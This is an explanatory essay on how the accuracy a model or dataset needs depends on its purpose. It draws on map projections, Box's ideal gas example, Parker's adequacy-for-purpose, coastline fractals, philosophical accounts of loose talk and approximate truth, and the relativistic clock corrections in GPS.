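# When a simplified model is good enough: how the accuracy required of a theory or dataset depends on the task

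## What it means for a model to be good enough for a task

A model is a simplified description of part of the world, called its target system. Equations, computer simulations, maps and trained neural networks can all be models. Every model omits or distorts some of its target, and the task determines how much it can omit or distort before it becomes useless. A street plan that treats the Earth as flat is good enough for someone crossing a city on foot, but a pilot who planned a flight from New York to Beijing with a ruler and a flat wall map would burn nearly four hours' worth of extra fuel.

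Both cities lie near the fortieth parallel. On a Mercator map, the projection that navigators favoured for centuries, the line due west between them looks like the shortest route. ThatsMaths' *From Sailing on a Rhumb to Flying on a Geodesic* (2017) gives its length as 14,500 km. The great circle over the Arctic, the shortest path on a sphere, is 11,000 km. The two kinds of route nearly coincide on short trips away from the poles, so the walker never notices the difference.

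Treating the ground as flat is an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that makes a model easier to use. Leaving house colours off a street plan is milder, because the omission asserts nothing false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* treats omission and distortion as two kinds of idealization and notes that many models contain both.

Surveyors know quite exactly what flatness costs. The US National Geodetic Survey divides the country into zones and gives each a flat grid. For a zone *w* kilometres wide on level ground, Dennis, in *The Future is Here*, gives the mismatch between distances on the grid and distances on the ground as

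δ = ±(*w*/4*R*)² ≈ ±0.00154 *w*² parts per million,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and one part per million is a millimetre in a kilometre. The survey aimed for 50 parts per million in the zones it designed itself, which allows a width of 180 km. Engineers who want the mismatch to be negligible typically ask for 20, and their zones can be only 114 km wide. Those figures are tolerances: a tolerance is the largest error that a task can bear. The widths mark out a regime of validity, the range of conditions in which a model's errors stay below a stated size. A flat grid therefore has no single regime of validity. It has one for each tolerance, and hills shrink all of them. For a city 30 km across the formula gives about 1.4 mm per kilometre. (The formula has a regime of its own: it is good to within 1% for zones up to 1,200 km wide, between 70° north and 70° south.)

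A long route can also be divided into segments short enough for a flat map to be good enough for each. NavWorld's *The Long and the Short of Flights* describes how Charles Lindbergh planned his 1927 flight from New York to Paris. He drew the great circle on a chart whose projection makes great circles straight, divided it into 100-mile segments and copied their endpoints onto a Mercator chart. Joining those points with straight lines gave a route 140 nautical miles shorter than a single straight line on the Mercator chart.

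### Accuracy, precision and resolution

"Error" covers several things that matter differently to different tasks. *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) distinguishes them with a dartboard analogy. Accuracy is how close a dart lands to the bullseye, which stands for the true value. Precision is how tightly repeated throws cluster, wherever on the board they land. Resolution is the thickness of the dart's point, or more generally, the smallest difference in space, time or kind that a description records. For example, a rain gauge read to the nearest millimetre has finer resolution than one read to the nearest centimetre.

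Suppose a rain gauge shows 35 mm after a storm, but wind has carried some of the rain past its mouth. A row of identical gauges might all show 35 mm, which would be precise but inaccurate. A meteorologist who corrects for the wind might get 41 mm, perhaps slightly too much. Both numbers can be useful even though neither is right. We know that 35 mm is too low, so more than 10 mm must have fallen, and if we also know that 41 mm is too high, we can rule out more than 100 mm.

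### Which wrong models are useful

The statistician George Box used "All models are wrong but some are useful" as a section heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). The first half had already appeared in print in 1976, according to SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). Box's example was the ideal gas law, *PV* = *RT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often close enough, and its form comes from a physical picture of how molecules behave. Box thought it pointless to ask whether such a model is true and asked instead whether it is "illuminating and useful".

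The slogan alone could be used to excuse almost any model, because it doesn't specify which models are useful or for what. In a 1987 textbook quoted by Today in Science History, Box and Norman Draper asked a harder question: "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful".

The 1979 paper contains the beginnings of an answer. Let a result *y* depend on some quantity β, and suppose the modeller assumes the value β₀ when the real value is β. The error in the result is then roughly

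ε ≈ (β − β₀) × φ,

where φ is the rate at which *y* changes as β changes. A large falsehood does little harm if φ is small, and a slight one can ruin the result if φ is large. Box's illustration comes from statistics, where it is common to assume that measurement errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Real errors often include more extreme values than that. Tests that compare the averages of several groups hardly react to the difference. Bartlett's test, which compares how widely the groups are spread, reacts so strongly that a departure too small for routine checks to reveal can invalidate its result. So the same false assumption, about the same data, is harmless for one question and dangerous for another. Box's advice was to guard in advance against departures that are likely, harmful and hard to detect.

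### Adequacy for a purpose

Box's formula does not cover who uses a model, how, or for what purpose. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, includes these in the definition of a good model. For Parker, a purpose is a goal, such as predicting a flood or teaching geography, and a model can be adequate for it in two senses.

A model is adequate in an instance if using it achieves the goal, even if by luck. If a climate scientist concludes from a model that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and the conclusion is correct, the model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often lead to wrong conclusions about other changes in the climate. A model is adequate in a type of use if particular users, using it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve the goal. How likely success must be depends on what is at stake. Anyone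 deciding whether to rely on a model before the outcome is known needs it to be adequate in this stronger sense.

Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level along a coast when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the surge at particular places will pass preset danger levels within a 48-hour forecast period. They follow a set procedure under ordinary conditions, with no power cuts and a climate like today's. The model is adequate if forecasters using it this way would very probably get the yes-or-no answer right. Its predictions of water height can be quite inaccurate, provided the errors seldom put a forecast on the wrong side of a danger level.

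Five things therefore have to fit together: the target system, the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal. A model can represent its target well and still fail because it doesn't suit one of the other four. Parker's examples are a delicate classroom apparatus that vibrations in the room disturb, and equations too intricate for their users to find the explanation in them. A forecasting model can fail in a subtler way, when one of its idealizations amplifies errors common in estimates of the starting conditions. The same model might do well with a better way of estimating those conditions.

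Some goals can also be met to different degrees. If the goal is to improve what Illinois high school students know about world geography, any gain is a success, but a larger gain is better. Parker ranks the possible achievements from the least acceptable to the most desired, and considers a model fitter for the purpose if it reliably reaches a higher rank.

An evaluator who follows Parker often cannot assess a model one aspect at a time and add up the results, because a large error in one component may cancel an error in another, or a forecaster may routinely correct for it afterwards. That method does suit the rival view, which measures a model by how accurately and completely it represents its target, with a perfect replica as the ideal. More detail can even make a model less useful. Parker cites a study of water policy in the Rhine delta, in which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues had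 to compare many courses of action up to 2100 within a five-year programme. They needed a model fast enough to run repeatedly and simple enough to explore with the people the policies would affect.

Success in past tests may not show that a model is good enough for a new task. Scientists don't want to wait for a reactor breach to test a model of how radioactive material drifts, so they test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, good results are only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor.

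Parker answers four objections. One comes from the philosopher Joel Katzav, who doubts that anyone can establish whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins, and would ask only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, that it is easier to show a model is adequate for this purpose, and that if a model can't be shown to be adequate for any purpose of interest, the problem is the available evidence. Another objection is that scientists sometimes simply want an accurate representation. Parker answers that this can be the purpose.

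Another objection is that it is unfair to fault an excellent model because its user is confused or the procedure around it is sloppy. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that kind of use, and that the remedy may well be to change the procedure. The last objection is that fidelity is what really matters, and will be all that matters once computers are fast enough. Parker grants that highly faithful models are often desirable. But limits on what people can understand may outlast limits on computing, and scientists working now can fail because a model is too slow or too opaque, as well as because it is inaccurate.

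These replies hold up, though the one about accurate representation has a price. If fidelity can be a purpose, Parker's account excludes no standard that the rival view would apply. It denies only that fidelity is the standard by default. A later caution comes from hydrology, where Beven et al. (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, call fitness for purpose "clearly a subjective concept" and want the people affected to help define it. That is right about the choice of goal and tolerance, which somebody has to make. Once they are fixed, whether the forecasters get the surge right often enough is a matter of fact. (Whether truth itself varies with scale is a separate dispute.)

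### Data as descriptions

Bokulich and Parker argue that datasets, like models, are representations whose quality depends on their use. Data are records of an interaction between an instrument or observer and the world, so the instrument, the surroundings and the method of recording all affect the data.

In their rain gauge example, a meteorologist adds up a year of weekly readings, with no correction for wind, and gets a total within 8% of the truth. The readings were adequate if the goal was to be within 10%, but not if it was 5%. With wind records and a reliable equation for how much rain the gauge misses because of wind, the same readings might meet the 5% goal, so a dataset's adequacy depends partly on what else its user has.

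Even a large error is sometimes harmless. To test whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a geologist needs to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A dating method that is off by several million years is good enough if it is precise and shifts both dates by the same amount. Dating the two events with methods that have different biases would make the comparison unreliable.

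In other cases, a modest loss of resolution matters a lot. Shaun Marcott and colleagues combined records from 73 sites to reconstruct global temperature over the past 11,300 years, partly to find out how unusual recent warmth is. Their records smoothed away short swings in temperature, which made past temperatures look more stable than they were and recent warmth more unusual. They ran their method on artificial data containing such swings to estimate how much variation it missed. Correcting for this lowered their estimate of how much of the period was cooler than recent temperatures from 82% to about 72%. The smoothing would have mattered far less for a question about the slow trend over thousands of years.

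Coarser data can be the better choice when finer data would take too long to process or would hide a regional pattern in local detail. Parker, Carey and colleagues warn researchers in *An adequacy-for-purpose perspective for the environmental sciences* against using the "best available" dataset or model for a purpose it does not suit.

Engineers who build machine-learning systems use much the same definition. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines data quality as fitness for the intended purpose, and *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), which concerns vehicles, uses nearly the same phrase. Applying the definition is harder than agreeing on it, because engineers must still find out which flaws matter for the system at hand.

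### How training turns data into a model

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, up to billions or more in the largest networks. Before training, its outputs are useless. In the simplest kind of training, developers supply examples that pair an input, such as this morning's pressure and humidity, with the output they want, such as the day's rainfall. The wanted outputs are the training target. A formula called a loss function scores how far each output is from its target, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the average loss. In other kinds of training, the target is a score that the network should make as high as possible.

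The loss function used to train a neural network determines which errors count most, and so which approximation the network learns. Suppose three mornings look identical to the instruments, and the rainfall that follows is 0, 0 and 60 mm. The network has to give the same forecast for all three. The best forecast is the average, 20 mm, if the loss is the squared error, and the median, 0, if the loss is the absolute error. The average is more useful for adding up the water that will reach a reservoir, and 0 is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since it is right two days out of three, but neither forecast would warn anyone of a flood.

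*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that developers want a low expected error and approximate it with the average loss on the data they have. Bokulich and Parker observe that a large quantity of data can make up for a good deal of noise, because useful patterns can still be found when errors scatter in all directions. More data does not correct an error that is always in the same direction. A network trained on readings from a thousand rain gauges that all lose rain to the wind will learn to predict the amount gauges catch, which is less than the amount that falls.

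The stand-in also fails under distribution shift, when the situations in which people use a network differ from those it was trained on. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) describes the gradual form. Networks trained on labelled examples go out of date once new observations stop following the old patterns, so a dataset that suited a task can stop suiting it even though nobody has changed an entry. In Parker's terms, the circumstances have changed while the model and the goal have stayed the same. The storm-surge forecasters' conditions of use included "a climate like today's". A training set has a similar condition, but usually nobody has written it down.

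## The length of a coast and the shape of France: is it truth that depends on scale?

The length of a coast is the best-known example of a quantity that has no definite value until somebody chooses a scale. To measure a coast on a map, a geographer can set a pair of dividers to a fixed opening, walk them along the shore and multiply the number of steps by the opening. A narrower opening gives a larger total, because shorter steps follow the shore into bays, and eventually into the inlets within them, where longer steps cut straight across.

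The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson compared measurements of this kind for several coasts and land frontiers, in work published in 1961. For a circle, the total settles towards a fixed number as the steps shrink. For the coasts and frontiers it kept growing, and Richardson found a simple formula for the growth. Nobody took much notice until the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain?*, gave the formula a geometrical meaning. It is

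L = M × r^(1−D),

where L is the measured length, r is the length of the ruler (the opening of the dividers), and M and D are constants for the particular coast. M is the length that a ruler of one unit would give. D sets how fast the length grows as the ruler shrinks. If D is 1, the exponent is zero and the ruler makes no difference. For the west coast of Britain, which Richardson chose because it looked like one of the most irregular in the world, D is about 1.25. Shortening the ruler from 100 km to 1 km therefore multiplies the length by 100^0.25, or about 3.2, provided the formula holds over the whole of that range. The other values of D that Mandelbrot reports give smaller factors:

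| Coast or frontier | D | Growth in length when the ruler shrinks from 100 km to 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| West coast of Britain | 1.25 | × 3.2 |
| Land frontier of Germany, about 1899 | 1.15 | × 2.0 |
| Frontier between Spain and Portugal | 1.14 | × 1.9 |
| Coast of Australia | 1.13 | × 1.8 |
| Coast of South Africa | 1.02 | × 1.1 |

Listing a single length for the coast of South Africa in an almanac does little harm, but a figure for the west coast of Britain means very little without the size of the ruler used to measure it.

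Mandelbrot explained the formula by supposing that any stretch of a coast statistically resembles a reduced copy of the whole. A straight line consists of 4 quarter-size copies of itself, and a square consists of 16. If a shape consists of N copies of itself, each scaled down by a factor of k, its dimension is D = log N / log k, which is 1 for the line and 2 for the square. A coast-like curve can be built from a crooked line of six straight pieces, each a quarter as long as the distance between the line's two ends. Repeatedly replacing every straight piece with a smaller copy of the original crooked line produces a curve of dimension log 6 / log 4, about 1.29, which is close to that of Britain's west coast. Each round makes the pieces a quarter as long and the whole line one and a half times longer, so the length grows without limit.

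The measured length of a real coast cannot keep growing forever as the ruler shrinks. Mandelbrot quotes the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who wrote in 1954 that the left bank of the Vistula, measured precisely enough, would be ten, a hundred or even a thousand times as long as on a school map. If the bank were as crooked as the west coast of Britain, a factor of ten would require a ruler 10,000 times shorter. A factor of a thousand would require one a trillion times shorter, which would shrink a kilometre to a nanometre, a few atoms across. At that size there is no riverbank to measure, only moving molecules of water and mud, so Richardson's formula, like a flat survey grid, is valid only within limits.

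Mandelbrot called length "usually meaningless" for geographical curves, because they lack scale separation, which is a wide gap between the sizes that matter to a task and those of the details left out. Someone measuring a garden wall to work out how much ivy would cover it can ignore the roughness of the bricks, which is tiny compared with the wall and doesn't change the amount needed. On a coast, bays grade into coves and coves into gaps between boulders, with no clear size below which features stop counting as geography.

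"Meaningless" is too strong, though. A length without a ruler is incomplete, in the way that "the station is ten minutes away" is incomplete until we know whether the speaker is walking or driving. A length with its ruler stated is simply true or false. (Strictly, the method needs stating too. Mandelbrot mentions another way to define the length at scale r, as the shortest path over land that never strays more than r from the sea, and it need not give the same total.)

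### Austin's hexagon

Shapes raise a similar problem. In *How To Do Things with Words*, based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 1955, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin asked whether it is true that France is hexagonal. He thought the description was good enough for a top-ranking general, perhaps, but not for a geographer. He imagined someone insisting that it must still be either true or false, and he refused to choose. He said that "the right and final answer" is that it is a rough description.

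Another of Austin's examples, the battle of the Alma, doesn't involve shape or length. Lord Raglan commanded the British, but some of his subordinates never received his orders, and the soldiers largely won the battle by themselves. A school book can reasonably say that Raglan won it, but a historian should be more careful, and the school book's statement would not be grounds for giving Raglan a medal.

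Longworth, in *J. L. Austin (1911–1960)*, argues that, for Austin, someone who calls France hexagonal can be saying something true, though it is easy to read Austin as denying this. On Longworth's reading, the sentence "France is hexagonal" has no truth value of its own, because people can use it to make different statements on different occasions. When a speaker's purposes are clear, the statement they make with it can be perfectly true. If someone said it out of the blue, for no evident purpose, nothing would settle which statement they had made.

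### Is a rough description true, false or neither?

The strictest philosophers and linguists would call the general's statement false. Peter Unger argued in the 1970s that "flat" is an absolute term, which Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, explains as one that applies without qualification: a flat surface is one that is not at all bumpy. If you say that the pavement is flat, Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter. But nothing can be flatter than something flat, so the pavement was not flat after all. The same reasoning applies to the desk, and in the end hardly anything counts as flat. It would also imply that France is not hexagonal.

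David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, accepted that "flat" is absolute but rejected Unger's conclusion. Lewis thought that every conversation has a standard of precision, which the speakers can shift by what they say. If you say that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standard drops enough to make your remark acceptable, and "France is hexagonal" becomes acceptable too. If someone points out how Italy differs from a boot, the standard rises and "France is hexagonal" is no longer acceptable. Unger's comparison with the desk raises the standard in the same way, and bumps in the pavement that were too small to matter before now count. Your earlier remark that the pavement is flat was still true enough when you made it. It doesn't conflict with Unger's, just as "it is morning", said in the morning, doesn't conflict with "it is afternoon", said later in the day.

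Lewis also noticed that standards go up more easily than they come down. The person who demands more precision seems to be in the right, even when the demand gets in the way of what everyone is trying to do. This partly explains why Unger's argument feels like a discovery about pavements. But Lewis admitted that valid reasoning can lead from premises that are true enough to a conclusion that isn't. If three minutes never matter, then 3:00 is as good as 3:03, which is as good as 3:06, and after twenty such steps 3:00 is as good as 4:00. Anyone who chains approximations together has to check at the end that the total error is still tolerable.

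David Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, hold that almost no English sentence is true, but unlike Unger, they do not hold that those sentences are false. They start from ambiguity, arguing that a sentence with two meanings is neither true nor false until something settles which meaning is intended. Vague words such as "bald" have many equally good precise meanings, and context hardly ever narrows them down to one, so sentences containing them are almost never true or false. Braun and Sider call a sentence "approximately true" if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise, as "a man with no hairs on his head is bald" is. Speakers can treat such a sentence as true and ignore the vagueness, because the differences between the precise meanings don't affect anything they care about. They can't do this with "five piled stones are a heap", which is true on some precise meanings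 and false on others.

Braun and Sider's theory does not cover every kind of roughness. If a jar holds 256,292 pennies and someone says 256,291, most people would call that approximately true. Braun and Sider point out that it isn't approximately true in their technical sense, because the number is precise and wrong. In *Truth and imprecision*, the philosopher Josh Armstrong distinguishes vague words, which have borderline cases, from imprecise statements, which can be inexact even when their words have precise meanings, as when a speaker puts a crowd of 7,998 at 8,000. Austin's example of calling France hexagonal is mostly imprecise rather than vague, since "hexagon" has a clear geometrical meaning and France plainly doesn't fit it.

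#### Loose talk

In *Pragmatic Halos*, the linguist Peter Lasersohn (1999) argues that if Mary arrives fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is literally false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. On his account, each expression has a strict meaning and a "halo" of alternatives that differ from it only in ways the speakers can ignore. The halo of "three o'clock" might include every moment within a few minutes of three. A loose statement is acceptable if some combination of these alternatives would make it true. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo without changing the strict meaning.

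The best evidence that a loose statement is false is that stating the exception seems to contradict it. "More or less all the townspeople are asleep, although some are awake" makes sense. "The townspeople are asleep, although some are awake" sounds like a contradiction, which is odd if the first half already allowed for a few people being awake. Sam Carter, in *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, finds the same clash in "Lena arrived at 9pm, but she did not arrive before 9.02pm". Armstrong adds that someone who said 8,000 people came to the rally will usually concede the point when told that only 7,998 did. Armstrong nevertheless argues that the loose statement is literally true, by allowing one sentence to express several propositions at once.

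Carter's other evidence is a problem for halos. "Lena arrived at nine, but she didn't arrive at nine exactly" sounds fine, but "Lena didn't arrive at nine exactly, but she arrived at nine" sounds strange. The two sentences have the same strict truth conditions, so truth conditions and context alone cannot explain the difference. Carter concludes that a loose statement also changes the standards for what follows. Lewis's observation about standards would lead us to expect the same, since "exactly" raises them and they are slow to come down again.

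Which errors matter depends on the task, and for choosing a description this point is more useful than the literature's discussion of the word "true". Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting outside a town for its people to fall asleep. A few insomniacs pottering about at home wouldn't affect the attack, but the same number of wakeful lookouts would ruin it. Closeness to the truth therefore depends on who is awake as well as how many people are. In a sleep experiment that needs every subject asleep, even one exception is too many.

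A literally true statement can even be worse than a literally false one. In one of Carter's examples, people are deciding whether there is enough food at home to make dinner, and the fridge contains three eggs, a bottle of beer and half a pot of yoghurt. Saying "The fridge is empty" gives them the right idea, although it is strictly false, while the strictly true "The fridge isn't empty" might leave them without dinner.

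### Whether things themselves depend on scale

So far the dispute has been about sentences. James Ladyman and Don Ross make a bolder claim about the world, that what exists depends on the scale at which one looks. Ladyman and Lorenzetti describe this as a form of scientific realism, meant to cover the objects of sciences such as biology as well as physics. It rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, roughly a regularity that lets us describe and predict things without listing every detail.

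The usual illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A small pattern of cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand steps without working out what each cell does in between. Because the prediction is correct, it would be unreasonable to call the glider an illusion, even though no single cell is a glider or moves.

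This view explains the Vistula case well. A ruler a nanometre long fails because there is no bank at that scale, not because our description of the bank is too crude. The view explains less about Austin's example, because France has the same border whether or not somebody calls it a hexagon, and the general and the geographer are talking about the same country. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, David Wallace (2024) thinks that real patterns explain only part of how physics can describe particles at one scale and continuous matter at another. Wallace looks for the rest of the explanation in mathematical structure, which he takes to be more basic than any list of objects.

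Catherine Elgin argues that some falsehoods are "true enough" to help us understand things. On her account, a physicist understands gases better by using the ideal gas law, because the falsehood brings out a feature that real gases share and that would otherwise be hard to see. The philosopher Elay Shech explains that this needs an argument because a false premise does not normally justify a conclusion, yet science is full of idealizations, including infinite populations and fluids without viscosity. The most obvious defense is that the idealization is close to the truth in the respect that matters. But an infinite population can be close to a finite one only in what it implies, such as how little chance affects the spread of a gene, and not in size. Somebody has to check those implications for each use.

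In *Modeling Truth*, Paul Teller (2016) applies the same reasoning to truth itself. He agrees with Braun and Sider that hardly anything we say is true if truth requires perfectly precise meanings. But he considers that picture of truth a valuable idealization for studying how language is put together. On this view, philosophers who ask whether "France is hexagonal" is exactly true are using a simplified model of language outside the range where it works well.

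### How wrong is a flat Earth?

Most of these writers, whatever their view of truth, need some false claims to be more wrong than others. The science writer Isaac Asimov (1989) argued for this in *The Relativity of Wrong*. A student of English literature had written to him that people in every century think they have understood the universe and are always wrong, so modern science must be wrong too. Asimov replied that people were wrong to think the Earth flat and wrong to think it a sphere, but that anyone who thinks the two equally wrong is "wronger than both of them put together".

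Asimov compares the theories by how far the Earth's surface would curve away from a straight line over a mile under each one. The figure is zero for a flat Earth and about 8 inches for a sphere of the Earth's size. The Earth bulges at the equator, where its diameter is 44 km greater than from pole to pole, and Asimov puts the resulting range at 7.973 to 8.027 inches. In 1958, measurements from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator, which changes the figure by millionths of an inch. Each correction is far smaller than the one before, so the student has no reason to expect the next one to give the Earth a completely different shape, such as a cube.

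Asimov says only that the difference of eight inches in a mile "mounts up". It does so quickly, because the drop grows with the square of the distance. The drop is 67 feet over 10 miles, enough to hide the hull of a ship, and about a mile and a quarter over 100 miles.

Asimov's ranking depends on the question, though. The flat-Earth theory is nearly right about the ground underfoot, but as Asimov notes, it implies that the surface either has an edge or goes on for ever, both of which are far from true. A single theory can be slightly wrong about curvature and completely wrong about whether a traveller heading west will come home from the east. For the same reason, Asimov's conclusion that old theories are "not so much wrong as incomplete" understates their error. The flat-Earth theory is wrong about the horizon, not incomplete, because it makes a definite but false prediction about departing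 ships.

### Does this make truth a matter of opinion?

If people choose the ruler and the tolerance, they can seem to choose the truth as well. Mandelbrot expected geographers to disagree about which ruler to use, and no feature of a coast determines which is right. Lewis's account might seem to make this problem worse, since a speaker can lower the standard of accuracy just by speaking carelessly, if nobody objects.

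However, people choose only which question to ask. Two surveyors who report different lengths for the same coast do not disagree if one used a 100 km ruler and the other a 1 km ruler. If they used the same ruler in the same way and their results still differ by a factor of two, at least one of them has made a mistake. The lengths at different scales also constrain one another. Suppose that shortening the ruler from 100 km to 10 km makes a coast 1.78 times longer. Then D is 1.25, and Richardson's formula predicts that going from 10 km to 1 km will multiply the length by 1.78 again. Surveyors can test this prediction, and there would be no reason for it to succeed if lengths were matters of opinion.

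The same approach works for Austin's hexagon. A cartographer could lay the best-fitting hexagon over a map of mainland France and measure the widest gap between its edge and the real border. The claim that France is hexagonal to within a stated number of kilometres is true exactly when that number is at least as large as the gap. The general and the geographer can agree about the gap even though they need different tolerances.

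The speakers also have to say what the hexagon is for. If the gap between the hexagon and the border is small, the hexagon's area must be close to that of France, because the two differ only within a narrow strip along the edge. Its perimeter can still be far too short, since the real border can have any number of twists inside that strip. So whatever the speakers agree on, the same hexagon could give a good estimate of France's area and a very poor one of the length of its coast.

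Austin distinguished this from the pragmatist idea that the true is whatever works. His test is whether a statement is proper given the facts and the speaker's purposes, not whether it is convenient. A commander might find it convenient to tell nervous attackers that the town is asleep, but if the lookouts are awake, the statement is wrong by the attackers' own standard, even if it gets them moving.

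Some descriptions have no numerical tolerance. An essay on the website Meaningness points out that an engineer can calculate the largest error in a simple model of an amplifier, whereas a stretch of DNA may be "sort of" a gene but is never a gene to within an error bound. Biologists often cannot list the conditions under which their models hold. This is a fair objection to treating all good-enough descriptions as numerical approximations. Raglan's victory is another example, since it cannot be expressed as a percentage.

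A list of the distinctions that matter can replace the number. Did the army under Raglan's command take the field? Did his orders bring that about? Only the first question matters for the school book, while the committee that awards medals needs an answer to the second, and the evidence bears on each separately. Some vagueness will remain in "bring about", as it does in "good enough for a general". By Braun and Sider's test, the vagueness is harmless if every reasonable way of making the words precise gives the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the speakers have to say more about what they need to know before the facts can settle the question.

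## Satellite navigation: when Newton's physics is enough and when Einstein's is needed

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position and the time from the same signals. If all the satellite clocks run fast by the same amount, the time can be badly wrong while the position stays almost exactly right. Clocks in orbit run fast by an amount that Einstein's physics predicts but Newton's does not. Physicists and engineers disagree about what would have happened to the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite network, if its designers had ignored this effect.

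### Four satellites for four unknowns

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the ground, and at least four are above the horizon from almost anywhere on Earth. Each carries an atomic clock and continually broadcasts its position and the time. The signals travel at the speed of light, *c*, which is about 30 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A receiver with a perfect clock could subtract the time of transmission from the time of arrival, multiply by *c* and get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would be enough to find the receiver's position.

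Real receivers have cheap clocks. A clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second would put every distance out by 300 km, so the receiver treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown. If *D*ᵢ is the true distance to satellite *i* and *b* is the amount by which the receiver's clock is ahead, the measured distance is

pᵢ = Dᵢ + c × b.

Engineers call pᵢ a pseudorange because it is a distance with an unknown error. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for the three coordinates and *b*.

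Satellite navigation works only if the satellites' clocks agree with one another. In *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, the physicist Neil Ashby (2002), who advised the US standards laboratory on clocks and relativity, calculated that navigation to within a metre requires the clocks to agree to within about 4 nanoseconds.

### Why clocks in orbit run fast

In Newton's physics, time passes at the same rate everywhere, so a good clock keeps the same time in orbit as on the ground. Einstein's theories predict two differences.

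According to special relativity, a moving clock runs slow by a fraction v²/2c², where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. A GPS satellite travels at 3.87 km per second, which makes the fraction 0.83 × 10^−10. Over a day, the satellite's clock loses about 7 microseconds (millionths of a second).

According to general relativity, a clock higher up in the Earth's gravity runs fast compared with one on the ground, by a fraction

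(GM/c²) × (1/R − 1/r),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the Earth, *R* is the Earth's radius at the equator (6,378 km) and *r* is the radius of the orbit (26,561 km). This comes to 5.28 × 10^−10, a gain of about 45.7 microseconds a day.

The difference between the two is 38.4 microseconds. The Earth's rotation and equatorial bulge both slow clocks on the ground, which adds another 0.14. The official GPS specification, *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), gives the total: satellite clocks run fast by 4.4647 × 10^−10, or 38.6 microseconds a day. Light travels 11.6 km in that time, though most accounts round the numbers to 38 microseconds and 11 km. To compensate, engineers tune a clock before launch to 10.22999999543 MHz instead of 10.23, so that it appears to run at the right rate once in orbit.

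The effects of speed and gravity on a clock's rate cancel at an orbital radius of about 9,550 km, so a clock in a circular orbit there keeps time with the ground. Newton's physics gives the correct rate at that radius, even though it leaves out both effects. In lower orbits, the effect of speed is larger, and clocks run slower than those on the ground.

### The 1977 test

Some people involved in early GPS work doubted that these relativistic effects were real. Others expected a correction but were unsure of its size, or even whether the clocks would run fast or slow. The satellite NTS-2, launched in June 1977 with the first caesium atomic clocks in orbit, therefore carried a device that could shift the clock's frequency if necessary. Its operators left the device off for about 20 days and measured how fast the clock ran. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* reports that it ran fast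 by 442.5 parts in 10^12, compared with 446.5 predicted by relativity and zero by Newton's physics.

The original report, *Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS 2 Satellite* (Easton, Buisson and McCaskill, 1978), gives slightly different numbers. It compared the satellite with a clock in Panama that ran slightly fast, and correcting for this raised the measurement to 443.1 parts in 10^12. The prediction was 445.0, which was probably too low because of a mistake. *Relativity and GPS* (Ashby, 1993) traces an early value of 4.45 × 10^−10 to a missing term, the small contribution from the Earth's rotation. NTS-2 could not have exposed the mistake, because its measurement fell below both predictions by more than the difference between them.

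Ashby found the omission in the early days of GPS, but eight years passed before anyone changed the specification. The missing 1.2 parts in 10^12 amount to about 100 nanoseconds a day, or 31 m of light travel, in a system meant to locate people to within metres. GPS could run with the mistake because ground stations monitor the satellites' clocks and send up corrections for their errors, whatever the cause. The 1977 measurement also left a need for corrections, because although it agreed with the prediction to within 1%, the gap of 4 parts in 10^12 adds up to about 350 nanoseconds a day.

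### The disputed 11 kilometres

In the 2002 article, Ashby wrote that without corrections for relativity, clock errors would cause navigation errors of more than 11 km within a day and soon make GPS useless. The claim has been popular ever since. *Introducing Relativity in Global Navigation Satellite Systems* repeats it and adds that the system would fail within minutes, and *Gravitational time dilation, free fall, and matter waves* (2020) gives an error of several kilometres after a day. GPS World's *Inside the box* argues instead that the position would be unaffected.

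The equations show why. Suppose that every satellite clock is ahead by the same amount, Δ. Each signal then carries a time of transmission that is too late by Δ, so its journey seems too short by Δ, and the pseudorange becomes

pᵢ = Dᵢ + c × (b − Δ).

The receiver solves for its three coordinates and for whatever is in the bracket. It cannot tell *b* from Δ, but it doesn't need to. Subtracting one satellite's equation from another's makes this plainer:

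p₂ − p₁ = D₂ − D₁.

Both clock errors have gone. Four satellites give three independent differences of this kind, which are enough to find the three coordinates.

The 11 km error is a real error in the distance to each satellite, but a GPS receiver never relies on those distances alone. A receiver that had a perfect clock, relied on it and used only three satellites would typically place itself more than 11 km too high. An ordinary receiver has a cheap clock, so it has to use a method that also removes the error the satellites share.

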